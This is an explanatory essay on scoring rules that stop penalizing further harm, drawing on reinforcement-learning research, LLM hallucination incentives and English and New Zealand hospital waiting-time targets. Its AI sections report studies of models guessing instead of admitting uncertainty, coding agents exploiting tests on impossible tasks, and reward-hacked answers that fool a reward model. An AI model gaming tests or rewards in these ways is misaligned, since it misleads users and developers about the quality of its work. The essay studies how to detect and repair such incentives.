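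Other researchers have changed how safety budgets work. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also tracks accumulated violations but bases the penalty on a Huber function, which grows linearly for large values, so a large overrun should still be penalized more than a moderate one. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the remaining budget into a limit on each action. For example, splitting 4 remaining units evenly over 8 steps would allow 0.5 per step. Once nothing was left, the limit would allow only harmless actions, so exceeding the budget would make the rule stricter.

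Another option is to stop trading harm against reward at all. The agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) first finds the actions with the smallest expected amount of future violations, then picks the most rewarding of those. Its past violations are the same whichever action it chooses, so they don't make the next one count any less.

For agents that must keep operating after an accident, these designs are better starting points than ending the episode or applying a flat penalty. The older findings about flat penalties follow directly from the formulas, so they still apply wherever designers use such penalties.

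### Is a free action reward hacking?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that leaves out the simplest free actions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

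$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ must raise the proxy while lowering the true value. For example, a delivery robot might lose ten points for its first scrape and nothing for the second.

| Policy | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Scrape no cars | 0 | 0 |
| Scrape one car | −10 | −10 |
| Scrape two cars | −10 | −20 |

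Scraping the second car lowers the true value but does not change the proxy. No pair in the table satisfies both inequalities, so by this definition the proxy is unhackable relative to these three policies.

The result changes if the robot can choose at random between policies. Suppose it scrapes no cars in 2% of runs and two cars in the other 98%. Its expected proxy reward is −9.8 and its expected true value is −19.6. This scores higher on the proxy than always scraping one car, although it does nearly twice as much damage. The proxy is now hackable because scraping a second car adds no penalty.

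Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent may use any policy that sets action probabilities from the current state, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of the functions is constant. They also warn that their definition is strict, and that training on a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

In practice, a small reward can decide whether the robot scrapes the second car, so it doesn't need to choose at random. If driving through the second car's space saves time and the proxy gives 0.1 points for speed, the shortcut scores −9.9, which is better than the −10 for stopping after one scrape. A designer who looks for cases where the proxy rises as the true value falls would catch that shortcut but miss a robot that scrapes the second car without gaining any points.

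## Does pass-or-fail grading make a language model's further errors free?

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, usually grade answers to factual questions as right or wrong. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. A model that can't give the right answer has therefore already lost the point, and making something up doesn't lower its score any further.

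In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pass-or-fail grading helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods as fact. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly. It scores 0.1 on average if it guesses and 0 if it admits that it doesn't know. The grading therefore rewards guessing, even though the guess misleads the user nine times out of ten. A made-up answer is strictly free only if it has no chance of being right. Otherwise the model has an incentive to do harm, as English hospitals did under the old admitted standard, when they lost points for treating patients who had already waited too long.

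Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" is never the best response, because some answer always has a chance of being right. They also checked ten widely used tests of language models. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth might give partial credit for it.

### A penalty for wrong answers

If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the model is right with probability $p$, a guess is worth

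$$p - (1-p)L$$

on average, compared with 0 for "I don't know". With a penalty of 3, a guess at 10% confidence is worth −2.6, and guessing pays only above 75% confidence. In general, a designer who wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above $t$ should set the penalty at

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
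| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some school exams have penalized wrong answers for years. Kalai and colleagues say the question itself should state the penalty, so that the same model can guess freely when the penalty is small and hold back when it is large.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and tried a simple way of reducing hallucination. The model answers twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't.

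The reported scores imply that the method cut wrong answers by Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 28% to 9% of the questions, and right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer would reject the method if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if each error carried a penalty of 1, because the score would then rise from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same reversal.

When the questions stated penalties of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the method. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time, so telling a model the penalty for an error doesn't by itself make it careful enough.

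The experiment shows that accuracy scores favour models that guess. The argument also depends on how much those scores influence the models that companies build, which the experiment doesn't show. Experiments that change the reward during training give more direct evidence.

### Training models to admit uncertainty

*TruthRL* (2025) compared two rewards for training models. Models soon almost stopped saying "I don't know" when it scored −1, the same as a wrong answer, but kept saying it at a meaningful rate when it scored 0. So training with right-or-wrong rewards can teach a model not to admit uncertainty, regardless of how companies later compare test scores.

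Giving "I don't know" a middle score can also make training fail. A common training method has the model answer the same question several times, then reinforces the answers that scored above the group's average. *KARL* (2026) describes how fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer can lead a model to decline every question. All the answers in a group then get the same score, so none is above average and the model stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses the same collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai's proposal.

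Models also respond differently to the same reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of several rewards for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. At a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B answered 10.3% of the questions wrong, down from 32.5%, but it declined to answer 41% and got fewer right. At the same reward, Granite-3.3-2B declined to answer any of the questions.

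The problem with ordinary grading is that it scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, and a designer can fix that without adding a third score. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the model scores 1 for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. With this reward alone, the model could get a perfect score by declining every question. A separate penalty discourages it from moving far from its original behaviour, so it mostly declined questions that it would otherwise have got wrong. With a moderate penalty, it stayed as accurate as before.

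Any fixed penalty also builds one confidence threshold into the model. A developer who later wants a more cautious version generally has to retrain the model or use another one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) avoids this by training one model to follow whatever threshold the user states.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer together with its confidence $q$ that the answer is right. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

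$$c - (q-c)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade weather forecasts. Suppose the model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right. If it states 10% confidence, it gets 0.19 when it is right and −0.01 when it is wrong, an average of 0.01. If it states 90%, it gets 0.99 or −0.81, an average of −0.63. So even when its answer is probably wrong, the model still lowers its average score by overstating its confidence.

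When the model states its true chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some ways of grading confidence lack this property. Suppose the designer used the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result. If the model's best answer had a 50% chance of being right and it reported that confidence honestly, it would average $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or about −0.19. It could score 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

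The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, with either this reward or an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Some copies were trained on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of these examples, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained other copies on 15,000 maths problems.

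The calibration error below is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model's stated confidence is 90% and half its answers are right, the gap is 0.40.

| Test | Accuracy, right-or-wrong reward | Accuracy, confidence reward | Calibration error, right-or-wrong reward | Calibration error, confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
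| Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six unfamiliar sets of questions, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

On the unfamiliar questions, the model had a calibration error of 0.40 before either kind of training. Right-or-wrong training therefore made its confidence less reliable, while the new reward made it more reliable with almost no loss of accuracy.

The comparison slightly overstates the new reward's benefit, because the other copy had never practised stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge that copy's answers, the error on HotpotQA fell to 0.07. Most of the improvement on HotpotQA is therefore possible without changing the reward, though it takes two models. The model trained with the new reward still had a large error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, and it sometimes expressed high confidence in several answers that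 contradicted one another.

### How wrong is the wrong answer?

All these rewards treat wrong answers alike if they are stated with the same confidence. At the same stated confidence, a model that misstates a lift's weight limit by 10 kg gets the same penalty as one that misstates it by a tonne. Some side-effect penalties are insensitive to magnitude in the same way.

For longer answers such as biographies, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting the whole response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. A model that has already invented its subject's birthplace could then invent a career and children without lowering its score. They acknowledge this and say it would be natural to consider how many errors a response contains. They kept the grading simple because the real harm of an error depends on who is asking and why, which is hard for a general test to measure.

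### Answers that run too long

Developers often train models to reason at length before answering, and they cut off any response that reaches a length limit. They usually give every cut-off response the same penalty, so a solution that needed one more line scores no better than one that would never have finished.

*DAPO* (2025), a training method from the technology company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces this with a penalty that grows with length. Text length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a response of $n$ tokens, the length penalty is

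$$
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } n \le 16{,}384,\\[2pt]
-\dfrac{n-16{,}384}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384 < n \le 20{,}480,\\[6pt]
-1 & \text{if } n > 20{,}480.
\end{cases}
$$

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, before the length penalty. Past 16,384 tokens, another 1,000 tokens lower the score by about 0.24 points. Turning a wrong answer into a right one adds two points, so the extra reasoning is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 12 percentage points. If every response past 16,384 tokens lost one point instead, a model already over the limit could write another 4,000 tokens without lowering its score further.

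The graded penalty becomes flat again above 20,480 tokens, but this does no harm because the system stops the model there.

ByteDance's researchers worried instead that a flat penalty would confuse the model by punishing sound reasoning merely for being long. When they added the graded penalty to two earlier changes, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 38 to 41. The full method reached 50. Because they added the changes one after another, the three-point gain may depend on the two earlier changes.

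*VL Norm* (2025) found no such benefit. On a number puzzle with a smaller model, the graded penalty produced the shortest responses of the methods compared, which limited the model's exploration and performance. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) still builds on the idea, adapting the penalty to agents whose budgets vary from task to task.

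### Mild and severe safety failures

Companies also train models not to help with dangerous requests, such as questions about how to make a bomb. OpenAI used to reward its models for correctly choosing whether to comply or refuse. If a model wrongly complied, a vague overview and a detailed recipe counted as the same kind of failure.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes safe-completion training, which OpenAI switched to for GPT-5. Two graders score each reply from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness ($h$) and the other for safety ($s$), and the reward is $h \times s$. A reply with $h = 0.8$ gets 0.8 if it is fully safe, 0.4 if it is a borderline violation with $s = 0.5$, and 0 if the violation is severe. A refusal can also get a good score if it explains the risk and suggests a safe alternative.

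Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, an AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies and 42.7% of o3's as moderately or highly harmful. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe replies overall, so additional mild violations alone don't explain its lower percentage.

The two models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI also trained a pair that differed only in safety training. The one with safe-completion training was safer on requests whose purpose could be innocent or harmful, and its unsafe replies were less severe. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated a third fewer of its replies as clearly unsafe. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with crime, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably mild.

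This is good evidence that the whole package reduces severe failures. It can't show how much the graded safety score contributed, because the package also rewarded helpful refusals and gave the model new examples of partial answers to imitate.

Every severe violation also gets a reward of 0, however harmful the reply, because its safety score is 0. The formula multiplies safety by helpfulness, so a perfectly safe reply with a helpfulness score of exactly 0 would get the same reward as a bomb recipe. Graders would have to give even a curt refusal a helpfulness score slightly above 0 for it to earn more than the recipe.

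### What does an agent do once it can't pass?

Many language models now work as agents that run programs, edit files and send messages. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a deleted record or a completed payment may be impossible to undo. An agent whose behavior is decided by a pass-or-fail score has no reason to be careful with other people's files once it can no longer pass.

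Researchers have given agents tasks that can't be passed honestly, but mainly to see whether the agents cheat. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the tests for a coding task conflict with its written description, so an agent can pass only by exploiting the tests. Leading models often did this, and stronger models generally did it more. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran newer models on tasks from the same collection and found cheating rates from about 2% to 22%, with the highest in a mid-sized model.

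Cheating on these tasks raises the score by turning a fail into a pass. The agents had not yet definitely failed, and their behaviour shows what they will do to avoid failure. Carelessness after failure is different, because destroying a stranger's files can't win the point back.

Ghosh found that the number of consecutive failed tests predicted cheating no better than chance. Sixteen of the 55 cheats were in the agent's first version of the program, before it had run any tests. This counts against the idea that agents cheat mainly out of growing desperation. But a failed test is only a setback if the agent can try again, so these results are only weak evidence about agents that have failed permanently.

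Three other experiments come near the question from different sides:

- *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) makes tasks impossible by removing a file or disabling the tool that reads it, then checks whether the agent admits the problem. It tests honesty about failure.
- *The Missing Boundary* (2026) puts agents under pressure, such as an imminent deadline, but always leaves them a safe way to finish. Failure is never certain.
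- *The Energy Society* (2026) let simulated agents competing for energy pay a small price to sabotage a job. Only one agent ever did, four times in all. Sabotage cost energy, so the agents had a reason to avoid it that a free action wouldn't give them.

No experiment found so far directly tests whether language models become careless once failure is certain. The optimal controllers that kept driving through a restricted area after entering it once show what a perfect planner would do, but a language model may behave differently because it has learned from much more than a single score.

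The way developers train these models gives a reason to expect a milder effect. When every attempt at a task fails, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all the same score, and DAPO discards such tasks because the model can't learn from them. When some attempts pass, the failed ones still share one score, whether the agent left the files intact or wrecked them. So this reward trains the agent neither to do damage after failing nor to avoid it. As with the delivery robot, even a small reward for speed could favour doing damage.

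A direct test would fix the result partway through a task and then count damage that can't affect it:

1. Give a coding agent a pass-or-fail task in a folder that also holds other people's files. Let the quickest way to finish destroy some of them, and leave a slower way that doesn't. Keep the tests on another machine, so that the agent can't cheat.
2. Pause each run at the same step and make three copies. Tell one copy that its result is still open, one that it has failed for certain and one that it has passed for certain. Fix the last two results so that the messages are true.
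3. Ask every copy to finish the work, and count the files it destroys.
4. Repeat the experiment with a score that takes off points for each destroyed file, even after the result is fixed.

If agents become careless when their score can no longer change, the copies with fixed results should destroy more files than the copy whose result is still open, regardless of whether the fixed result is a pass or a fail. The difference should shrink in the fourth step. If only the copies that had failed destroyed more files, the more likely cause would be learning that they had failed.

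Such a test would be cheap. All of Ghosh's studies together cost about $318 in model fees, and about 430 runs of each copy would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in file destruction from 5% of runs to 10%. But a message about the score may not have the same effect as training on it, so researchers would also need to train two copies of a small model on tasks that continue after failure. One copy would get a flat penalty, and the other would lose points for later damage. Researchers would then compare how each treats the files once it has failed.

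## How can a designer find the actions that a metric leaves free?

A designer can look for free actions by reading the scoring rule, before anyone acts under it, to see where further harm wouldn't change the score. The designer can also look in records of what agents have done, which are the only way to tell whether agents take those actions.

### Reading the rule

The procedure is the same for a hospital target and a reward function:

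1. List every event that settles how the metric classifies a case, such as passing a time limit, leaving the building or having a first accident.
2. For each event, describe a specific case in which it has already happened.
3. Keep the classification fixed, make the harm worse and recompute the score. Flag the case if the score doesn't get worse.
4. Repair the harm instead, and recompute. Flag the case if the score falls.

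From 2009, for example, New Zealand's emergency target required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 emergency visits in a quarter and 940 of them end within six hours, so it scores 94%.

| Event that settles the case | How the harm gets worse | New score |
|---|---|---|
| The patient passes six hours | Leaves at hour 12 instead of hour 7 | 94% |
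| The patient moves to a short-stay unit just before six hours | Waits there ten more hours for a ward bed | 94% |
| The patient goes home after five hours | Comes back the next day, still ill, and leaves after four hours | 94.006% |

The first two rows show free actions. The third is worse because, if the return counts as a new visit, sending a patient home too early adds a second success (941 out of 1,001).

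A designer who followed step 4 would have found the fault in England's old admitted standard, under which a hospital lowered its score by treating people who had already waited too long.

The designer should try several amounts of extra harm, since comparing hours 7 and 13 would reveal a backstop at 12 hours, but comparing hours 7 and 8 would not. It also helps to recompute every score used to judge the agent, in later periods as well as the current one, because a harm that doesn't affect one score may affect another.

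### Comparing pairs of runs

A designer can test a reward function on trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions in a run. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose taking two trajectories that people would agree on how to rank and checking that the reward function ranks them the same way. When they tried this on nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, seven gave a crash a higher total reward than staying idle. The check only requires adding up rewards, so a designer can do it before training anything.

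A designer can find free actions by comparing trajectories that differ only after the failure. Suppose a car earns one point for every 10 metres of progress and loses 100 points for its first collision. After 500 metres it hits a parked car.

| What the car does next | Progress | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stops | 50 | −100 | −50 |
| B: drives another 300 metres safely | 80 | −100 | −20 |
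| C: drives the same 300 metres and hits a cyclist | 80 | −100 | −20 |

B and C differ only in the harm to the cyclist, and their totals are equal, so the metric adds no penalty for hitting the cyclist. C also scores higher than A, so the progress reward favors continuing when stopping would have been safer. A designer who compared only A with C would find a bad incentive but might attribute it to the progress reward alone and overlook the missing second penalty.

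Knox and colleagues also look for indifference points, where a benefit exactly offsets a risk under the reward function. In this example, the first collision cancels out 1,000 metres of progress, but the second carries no further penalty, so the car would score higher by hitting the cyclist to get even 10 metres further.

Another of their checks is whether the reward function leaves out an outcome that people care about. The example would pass because the reward includes collisions, so the designer has to ask about the second collision separately.

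These comparisons can miss an event that nobody thought to list, and they can't predict how an agent will behave.

### What a pile-up at the threshold shows

The English studies that found hospital trusts clustering at their targets used a density test, which compares how densely results are packed just below a threshold and just above it. If nobody is aiming for the threshold, the two densities should be about the same.

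McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, introduced the original version. It starts with a fine histogram in which no bar straddles the threshold. It then fits a smooth line through the bars on each side separately, giving most weight to those nearest the threshold, and compares the heights at which the two lines reach it:

$$\hat\theta = \ln \hat f_+ - \ln \hat f_-.$$

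Here $\hat f_+$ is the estimated density just above the threshold and $\hat f_-$ the density just below. If $\hat\theta$ is much larger than its standard error, the jump is unlikely to be due to chance. *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) gives a newer version that doesn't need the histogram, and Quinn and colleagues used it for the 18-week standard.

Liaqat, Gallier and colleagues (2021), in *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems*, applied McCrary's test to flu vaccination among hospital staff in England. From 2016/17, a trust that vaccinated enough of its frontline staff earned a payment, worth about £1.4 million on average. In 2019/20, when the target was 80%, $\hat\theta$ was 2.0 with a standard error of 0.5, so results were about $e^2$, or 7.4, times as dense just above the target as just below it.

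The pile-up also moved with the target, from 75% to 70%, back to 75% and then up to 80%. There was no pile-up in the four years before the national payment, when 70% was only a recommendation. The trusts were therefore almost certainly responding to the payment. But the data don't show whether the trusts stopped vaccinating once they had passed the target or adjusted their figures to reach it, and Liaqat and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

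The absence of a pile-up proves less than its presence because, as *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) explains, people produce one only if they can control their results precisely. McCrary found no pile-up at 50% of the vote in elections to the US House of Representatives, where parties try hard to win but can't fine-tune the vote. He found a clear one in votes on bills inside the House, where members can make deals before they vote.

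Opposite adjustments can also cancel out. In McCrary's example, teachers fail some pupils who had just passed, because summer school would help them, and pass an equal number who had just failed. The density stays smooth even though the teachers changed the results.

The test also needs enough results on both sides of the target. Liaqat and colleagues couldn't run it on a lower target of 50%, which earned part of the payment, because 99% of trusts had reached it. *Kernel Choice Matters for Local Polynomial Density Estimators at Boundaries* (2023) shows that noisy estimates also make a jump of a given size harder to detect. In most years before the pandemic, Quinn and colleagues' test used trusts within about 1.3 percentage points of the 92% mark. In 2020/21, so few trusts were near it that the test had to use a range of more than seven points on each side. The lack of a significant jump that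 year is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't one.

Even a clear pile-up is only indirect evidence of neglect after the threshold. It shows that staff care about the limit, which makes neglect more plausible, but it doesn't measure how long the remaining patients wait. Suppose two A&E departments each get 30 patients out in the ten minutes before the four-hour limit and two in the ten minutes after it, with 20 still waiting. One gets those 20 out within the hour, and the other leaves them until hour twelve. The density test gives nearly the same result for both because it depends on the cases near the limit.

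### How fast cases are resolved before and after

A more direct test is to follow the patients who are still waiting. The resolution rate, which statisticians call the hazard, is

$$h(t) = \frac{\text{patients treated during period } t}{\text{patients still waiting at the start of period } t}.$$

If 200 people are waiting at the start of the last month before a limit and the hospital treats 80 of them, the rate is 40%. If it treats 12 of the remaining 120 in the next month, the rate drops to 10%.

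Dimakou, Parkin and colleagues (2006), in *The impact of government targets on waiting times for elective surgery*, calculated these rates from about two million English hospital records a year. They found that a patient's chance of admission rose markedly as the wait approached the maximum allowed, and fell after it. When the maximum was cut from 15 months in 2001/02 to 12 months in 2002/03, the main peaks moved earlier, which is difficult to explain by the patients' illnesses.

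Hospitals varied a great deal. At Birmingham Heartlands & Solihull, the main peak moved from just over 15 months to 12. At the Royal Free in London, the chance of admission hardly depended on how long a patient had waited. Some national peaks also came after the limit, such as the one for orthopaedic surgery between 15 and 18 months in 2001/02. Hospitals had until March 2002 to meet the 15-month limit, so they may have been using the time before then to admit patients who had already waited longer.

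The study probably understates any neglect, because its data covered only patients whom hospitals eventually admitted. Suppose 100 patients pass the limit, and the hospital treats 10 of them the next month, treats 30 later and never treats the other 60. The true treatment rate for that month is 10%, but the records of completed waits include only the 40 treated patients, so the rate calculated from them is 25%.

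A drop in the rate at which patients leave after the limit can also make neglect look worse than it is. Suppose 100 patients are in A&E half an hour before the limit, 70 of them easy to send home and 30 in need of a ward bed. If staff hurry out 65 of the easy ones, 30 of the 35 who remain need a bed, so the rate will drop after the limit even if staff work just as hard for them. *Who breaches the four-hour emergency department wait time target?* examined about 374,000 visits to an Oxford emergency department and found that the 8.3% of patients who breached were more likely to be older and to have arrived at night or on a Monday.

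A shortage of staff or beds can also look like neglect. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* reports that yearly visits rose from 21.5 million to 22.9 million between 2011/12 and 2015/16, which would lengthen waits under any metric. Comparing equally ill patients just before and just after the limit would help to distinguish shortage from neglect, since a shortage should slow both groups. Dimakou and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because their records didn't show how urgent each case was.

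### Findlay's search for patients held back

Researchers often have only monthly totals. Findlay (2014), in *18-weeks targets push pressured Trusts into perverse patient scheduling*, found a way to use them to look for hospitals that were leaving long waiters on the list to protect their scores. The search covered 794 surgical services, each one a specialty at a particular trust, from May 2013 to March 2014. Findlay counted a service as holding patients back in a given month if it met three conditions:

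- It began the month with more than 8% of its list past 18 weeks, so there were plenty of long waiters to treat.
- It met both the admitted and the non-admitted targets that month, so few of the patients it treated had waited too long.
- It still had more than 8% of its list past 18 weeks at the end, so it hadn't solved the problem some other way, such as by sending patients elsewhere.

In an average month, 14% of the services that began with too many long waiters (roughly 27) met all the conditions. Over the eleven months, 33% met them at least once. These services were spread across 58% of trusts, so the problem wasn't confined to a few bad managers.

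The search tests a prediction from step 4 of the rule-reading procedure, that hospitals will avoid a repair that lowers their score. It is good evidence, but some of the services may have failed to put long waiters first without holding them back. The waiting-list standard allowed 8% of patients to be past 18 weeks, while the admitted standard allowed 10%. A surgical service with 9% of its list past the limit would fail the first standard, but it could meet the second by picking patients at random, because 9% of those it admitted would be long waiters.

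One service that Findlay describes is harder to excuse. Some of its patients had waited nearly a year, yet it treated mostly short waiters and stayed just inside the admitted target. From November 2013 to January 2014 it admitted many of its long waiters and breached the target, and waiting times stopped growing for a while. When it went back to meeting the target, waiting times grew again. Unless it had extra staff or beds for those three months, a shortage of them can't fully explain why it left long waiters on the list at other times.

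Findlay was encouraged that the other 42% of trusts seemed willing to miss the targets for the sake of their longest waiters. Some of those trusts may deserve less credit, because a trust without a large backlog could not have met the first condition.

### Measuring harm outside the score

Resolution rates measure delay, but the designer ultimately wants to know whether the agent did more damage. To find out, the designer needs a measure of severity that isn't part of the agent's score, such as deaths, pain or the number of files a coding agent destroyed.

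Dimakou, Dimakou and Basso (2015), in *The Asymmetric Effects of Waiting Time Targets in Health Care*, used this approach with English records from 1997 to 2005. They first looked at how the full range of waiting times at each hospital changed under the targets. Some hospitals treated everybody faster, but about 60% shortened the longest waits at least partly by making patients with short waits wait longer. They then compared outcomes that the targets didn't count. By 2005, the odds of dying in hospital or needing prolonged care had risen by a factor of 1.5 at the hospitals that lengthened short waits, relative to the others.

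The hospitals that traded one group against another may already have been under more strain, so the target may not have caused the whole difference. An earlier study found no systematic effect of the targets on patients' outcomes. The result also concerns patients in general. To detect neglect after a breach, a researcher would have to compare the outcomes of patients past the limit with those of similar patients who had not yet reached it.

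AI developers have begun to keep separate records for much the same reason. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends a behavioural audit alongside the reward, because the reward goes up when a model exploits it and developers can't detect the exploitation from the reward alone. The guide also recommends saving full trajectories so that developers can analyse old runs in new ways. This would be especially useful for finding free actions, since a developer may not think of counting destroyed files until long after training.

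*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) shows how little a high score can reveal. The researchers examined answers rated above 0.85 by a reward model, which is trained to score answers as people would. On a coding task, two of these answers were genuine and 303 exploited the scoring. The scores overlapped too much to tell them apart, but a signal from inside the reward model separated them clearly. The exploitative answers were cheating to gain a high score, not doing damage after the score was fixed. Still, a score that can't distinguish good answers from bad ones also can't distinguish a careful failure from a destructive one, so a designer needs to look at something other than the score.

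### When the records are wrong

All these tests fail if agents alter the records. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) looked for three signs of gaming at four hospitals under the six-hour rule. They used recorded lengths of stay from 2007 to 2012 and 68 interviews with doctors, nurses and managers from 2011 and 2012.

The simplest check was the last digit of the recorded stay. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about 10% should have left at exactly 360, the last minute that met the target. At one hospital the share reached 24% in 2011, and at another it was higher. At hospitals that had no target before 2009, the excess appeared only after the national target began.

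They also measured the height of the spike just before the limit, using patients whom the hospital admitted to a ward:

$$\text{spike} = a - \frac{b+c}{2}.$$

Here $a$ is the percentage who left in the last 15 minutes before six hours, and $b$ and $c$ are the percentages who left in the 15-minute periods just before and after that. If these are 9%, 4% and 2%, the spike is 6 percentage points. In 2009 only one hospital had a visible spike, and it was small. By 2012 one hospital had a spike of over 8 points, and the others had spikes of around 4.

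The last sign was a stay of less than 15 minutes. At one hospital, 24% of emergency patients in 2012 stayed less than 15 minutes, largely because the hospital sent patients referred by family doctors straight to a short-stay unit but still counted them as emergency visits. This added easy successes, but it may not have changed whether the hospital met the target. The hospital scored 97.8% in the last quarter of 2012. Without the stays under 15 minutes, it would have scored about 97.1%, still above the target, assuming their share was the same that quarter. The effect could be larger if many of these patients would have exceeded the time limit in the emergency department.

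The interviews help explain the numbers. Without being asked about gaming, staff at all four hospitals described "clock-stopping", or recording that patients had left when they were still in the department. Nobody independently checked the times. Gaming increased as hospitals opened short-stay units where they could move patients, and it was more common at hospitals close to the target. The researchers attribute the gaming mainly to senior managers' strategies. They report that patients did benefit from the target, mostly in its first 18 months, before the gaming intensified.

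The study covers only four hospitals, most of them large, and some moves to short-stay units were probably good care. But clock-stopping is a serious problem for anyone looking for neglect, because it records a likely breach as a success and leaves the rest of the patient's wait out of the count. If ten patients leave at hour eight but are recorded as leaving at 5 hours 58 minutes, the resolution rate shows a spike before the limit and no long waits after it. Clock-stopping can also put patients at risk directly. One staff member objected to taking people off the board early because "we need to know who is here".

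A designer can check the clock against a record that staff don't keep for the target, such as the time a patient reaches the ward or has a blood test. If the emergency department recorded a departure at 1:58 and the ward recorded an arrival at 2:40, somebody should find out where the patient was for those 42 minutes.

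## How can a designer put a cost back on further harm?

Once a designer has found a point after which further harm adds no penalty, the most direct repair is to change how the penalty grows from there. Patients A and B are a good test of such a change. A has waited 3 hours 50 minutes in A&E, B has waited seven hours, and one of them must wait another hour for a bed.

### What one more hour costs

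Suppose the hospital loses points for each patient's stay, and the designer is choosing between five rules:

- Single threshold: 10 points for a stay of more than four hours.
- Threshold with a backstop: 10 points after four hours and another 10 after 12, both measured from arrival.
- Average wait: 1 point for every hour of anybody's stay.
- Capped linear penalty: 2 points for every hour past four, up to a maximum of 20.
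- Squared penalty: the number of hours past four, multiplied by itself.

The table shows how many points the hospital loses by keeping a patient for one more hour.

| Extra hour | Single threshold | With backstop | Average wait | Capped linear | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from 3h 50m to 4h 50m | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| B, from hour 7 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| B, from hour 11½ to 12½ | 0 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
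| B, from hour 15 to 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| B, from hour 23 to 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 39 |

Under the single threshold, the hospital avoids a 10-point penalty by giving the first bed to A. The backstop doesn't change that, because B is still hours away from the second limit. Under the average, the penalty is one point for delaying either patient, so staff can choose by clinical need without affecting the score. The hospital scores slightly better by giving the bed to B under the capped penalty, and much better under the squared penalty.

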